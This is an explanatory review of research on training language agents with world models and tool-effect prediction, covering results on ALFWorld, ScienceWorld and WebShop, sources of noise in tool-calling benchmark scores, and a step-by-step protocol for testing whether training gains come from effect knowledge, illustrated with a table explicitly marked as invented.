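The trained world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Its predictions still added 9.5 points, compared with 13.5 from the real results, because a good guess about whether the target object would be there was often enough to rank the actions.

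Gao and colleagues then trained the agent on these rankings for one pass over 8,042 decisions, with no reward for completing tasks. Acting alone, the agent then succeeded on 65.3% of tasks, up from 57.1%. A control with the same data and number of updates trained the agent to prefer its own most common proposal, and success was 56.9%. Unlike in the audit, uninformative training did not improve success, probably because this agent had already learned to avoid the simplest mistakes. The control was also different, using a majority vote rather than a coin flip.

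Their full method, WM-PPO, does this throughout training. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a critic, and WM-PPO adds the rankings to it. For comparison, they ran PPO with the additional loss from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, which trains the agent to predict observations without asking whether they matter. These are success rates at the end of the main comparison:

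| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Training runs per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% | 3 |
| PPO plus next-observation loss | 85.4% | 35.6% | 1 |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% | 3 |

Predicting observations helped on ALFWorld but not on ScienceWorld, where an early wrong choice can make success impossible. In one task, the agent must focus on a non-living thing and put it in a box. Focusing on air is a valid command and the episode continues, but air can't go into a box. None of 24 continuations after that choice succeeded, compared with 19 of 24 after going to the hallway. The critics gave a much lower value to the state predicted after focusing on air. Late in ScienceWorld training, when the critic's values for two actions differed widely, the action it valued more led to the better outcome in 84% of the cases where the outcomes differed. When the values were close,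 the critic did little better than chance.

Prediction accuracy mattered for these rankings. Gao and colleagues trained one agent with a world model that they stopped updating, so its predictions got worse as the agent reached new states. The agent succeeded on 38.7% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 47.2% for the same method with a world model they kept updating. They ran this control only once.

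These results support the idea that effect knowledge improves decisions when it helps tell good actions from bad ones. They don't show that the agent itself acquired that knowledge, because the world model and the critic were separate models that the finished agent no longer used. The agent may have learned only which actions to prefer.

A related method keeps the knowledge in the agent. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first prompts the model to list its beliefs about the environment and the questions it needs answered before acting. The method then searches recorded transitions for evidence, and a larger model writes an answer that corrects wrong beliefs and resolves open questions where it can. The agent trains on these answers, then on a few demonstrations, then with GRPO on task success. Reported success rates are averages over three random seeds.

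| Preparation before task training | 1.5B model, ALFWorld | 1.5B model, WebShop | 7B model, ALFWorld | 7B model, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 59.4% | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| Predicting the next observation | 76.8% | 67.2% | 86.7% | 73.2% |
| Answering the agent's own questions | 83.1% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 76.6% |

Training to predict the next observation added between 2.1 and 7.8 points, and training on answers to the agent's questions added between 5.5 and 14.0. Before GRPO, next-observation training lowered the 1.5B model's ALFWorld success from 12.0% to 3.1%, while training on the answers raised it to 24.7%. The answers are more relevant to the agent's decisions, as Cai and colleagues intended, but they also contain a stronger model's advice. Training on answers to questions from unrelated situations would show how much the correct content matters.

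### Noise in tool-calling scores

Small choices in the evaluation can move a tool-calling score as much as the training does. Liu and colleagues ran five models on BFCL with ten random seeds each. Single-turn scores hardly moved, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3 points because an early difference changes everything after it. Other choices mattered more:

- Presenting the conversation in the model's own message format, instead of pasting the whole history into one message, raised multi-turn scores by about 6 to 8 points.
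- Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added about 2 to 5 points for models that reason before answering.
- A few extra instructions in the system prompt helped Qwen3-4B about as much as reinforcement learning did, or more.

An evaluator who changes any of these between the base model and the trained one may mistake the effect of that change for an effect of training. The format should also suit both models. If the test repeats an unusual format from training, the trained model has an advantage unrelated to its knowledge of the tools.

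Repeating an evaluation doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Gao and colleagues trained PPO three times on ALFWorld with the same settings, and success ranged from 52.2% to 70.1%. This range was partly due to timing. WM-PPO led PPO by an average of 24 points after 36 training iterations but by only 3.7 after 55. A gain at one checkpoint can mean that one method learns faster, so an evaluator should compare several checkpoints from each run.

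If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting a true difference $d$ between two conditions in four out of five experiments takes about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \cdot 7.84\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs per condition. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the 1.5B models that had trained on next observations varied by 2.8 points on ALFWorld. With that much variation, detecting the audit's 2.75-point advantage for true targets would take about 16 runs of each kind. Three runs are usually enough for an effect of 10 points, unless the training is as unstable as PPO was.

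### Running the comparison

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to check first whether knowledge of effects could raise the score. The evaluator gives the base model an accurate description of the relevant effects and runs the tasks. If the score doesn't change, even when the prompt tells the model to use the description, the tasks probably don't depend on that knowledge, or the model can't use it. If the score rises, the evaluator can use the following runs to test whether training supplied the knowledge.

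1. Save the base model, the finished agent and several checkpoints between them.
2. Repeat the training with a random reward. Check in the logs that most groups contain different rewards, since a group with equal rewards doesn't change the model.
3. If the training includes a loss or reward for predicting tool replies, repeat it once without that part and once with replies from other transitions. Keep the task reward, the number of steps and the settings the same.
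4. If the training rewards only task success, change the tool in a copy of the environment. For example, train one agent where `move_file` overwrites existing files and another where it keeps both, then test both agents in the original service. If they handle an occupied archive equally well, training on the real behaviour probably did not teach that effect.
5. Train each version with at least three random seeds. Test every checkpoint several times with the same prompt, message format and treatment of earlier reasoning.
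6. Divide the tasks, before seeing any results, into those where a particular effect decides success and those where it doesn't. Report pass@1 and pass@k for each group, along with accuracy on effect steps and the rates of looping and invalid calls.

The division in step 6 is useful because knowing an effect should help mainly where that effect matters, while looping less should help everywhere.

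The numbers below are **invented** to show how the comparison works. An office agent trains with GRPO on task success plus a loss for predicting tool replies. Half of its 200 test tasks depend on a tool effect such as overwriting. Each score is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs.

| Invented training run | All tasks | Tasks an effect decides | Other tasks | Effect steps predicted correctly |
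|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Random reward, no prediction loss | 49% | 22% | 76% | 31% |
| Task reward, no prediction loss | 56% | 30% | 82% | 36% |
| Task reward, mismatched replies | 55% | 27% | 83% | 24% |
| Task reward, true replies (the agent under evaluation) | 62% | 42% | 82% | 55% |

In this invented run, the agent gained 22 points. Its score was 7 points higher with true replies than with mismatched ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5, so correct information about tool replies caused about a third of the gain. The next table applies the possible patterns to this run.

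| Pattern | Conclusion it permits | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| A random reward raises the score about as much as the real training | The gain needs no information about the tools | No. It gives 9 of the 22 points |
| True replies score higher than both mismatched replies and no prediction loss | Correct information about replies caused part of the gain | Yes, 62% against 55% and 56% |
| True replies score higher than mismatched ones but no higher than no prediction loss | False replies did harm, and true ones may not have helped | No |
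| True and mismatched replies give equal scores, although predictions differ | Better predictions did not cause the gain on these tasks | Yes, but only on the tasks where no effect decides success (82% and 83%) |
| The advantage of true replies is largest on tasks that an effect decides | The agent probably uses what it learned about effects | Yes, 15 points there and −1 elsewhere |
| Predictions improve but the task score doesn't | The tasks don't need the knowledge, or the agent doesn't use it | No |
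| The score rises but accuracy on effect steps hardly changes | The gain came mostly from something other than the tested effects | Yes, for the run with the task reward alone |
| The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs | None, until there are more runs | No, but a 2-point difference would be |

An evaluator outside the company that trained the agent usually can't run most of these versions, but one with access to both the base model and the finished agent can still divide the tasks as in step 6. If the gain is equally large on tasks where effects don't matter, that suggests a general change in behaviour. A gain concentrated on tasks where effects matter is consistent with effect knowledge, but the agent may instead have memorised a safe routine for those tasks, so the evaluator should repeat them with changed tools.
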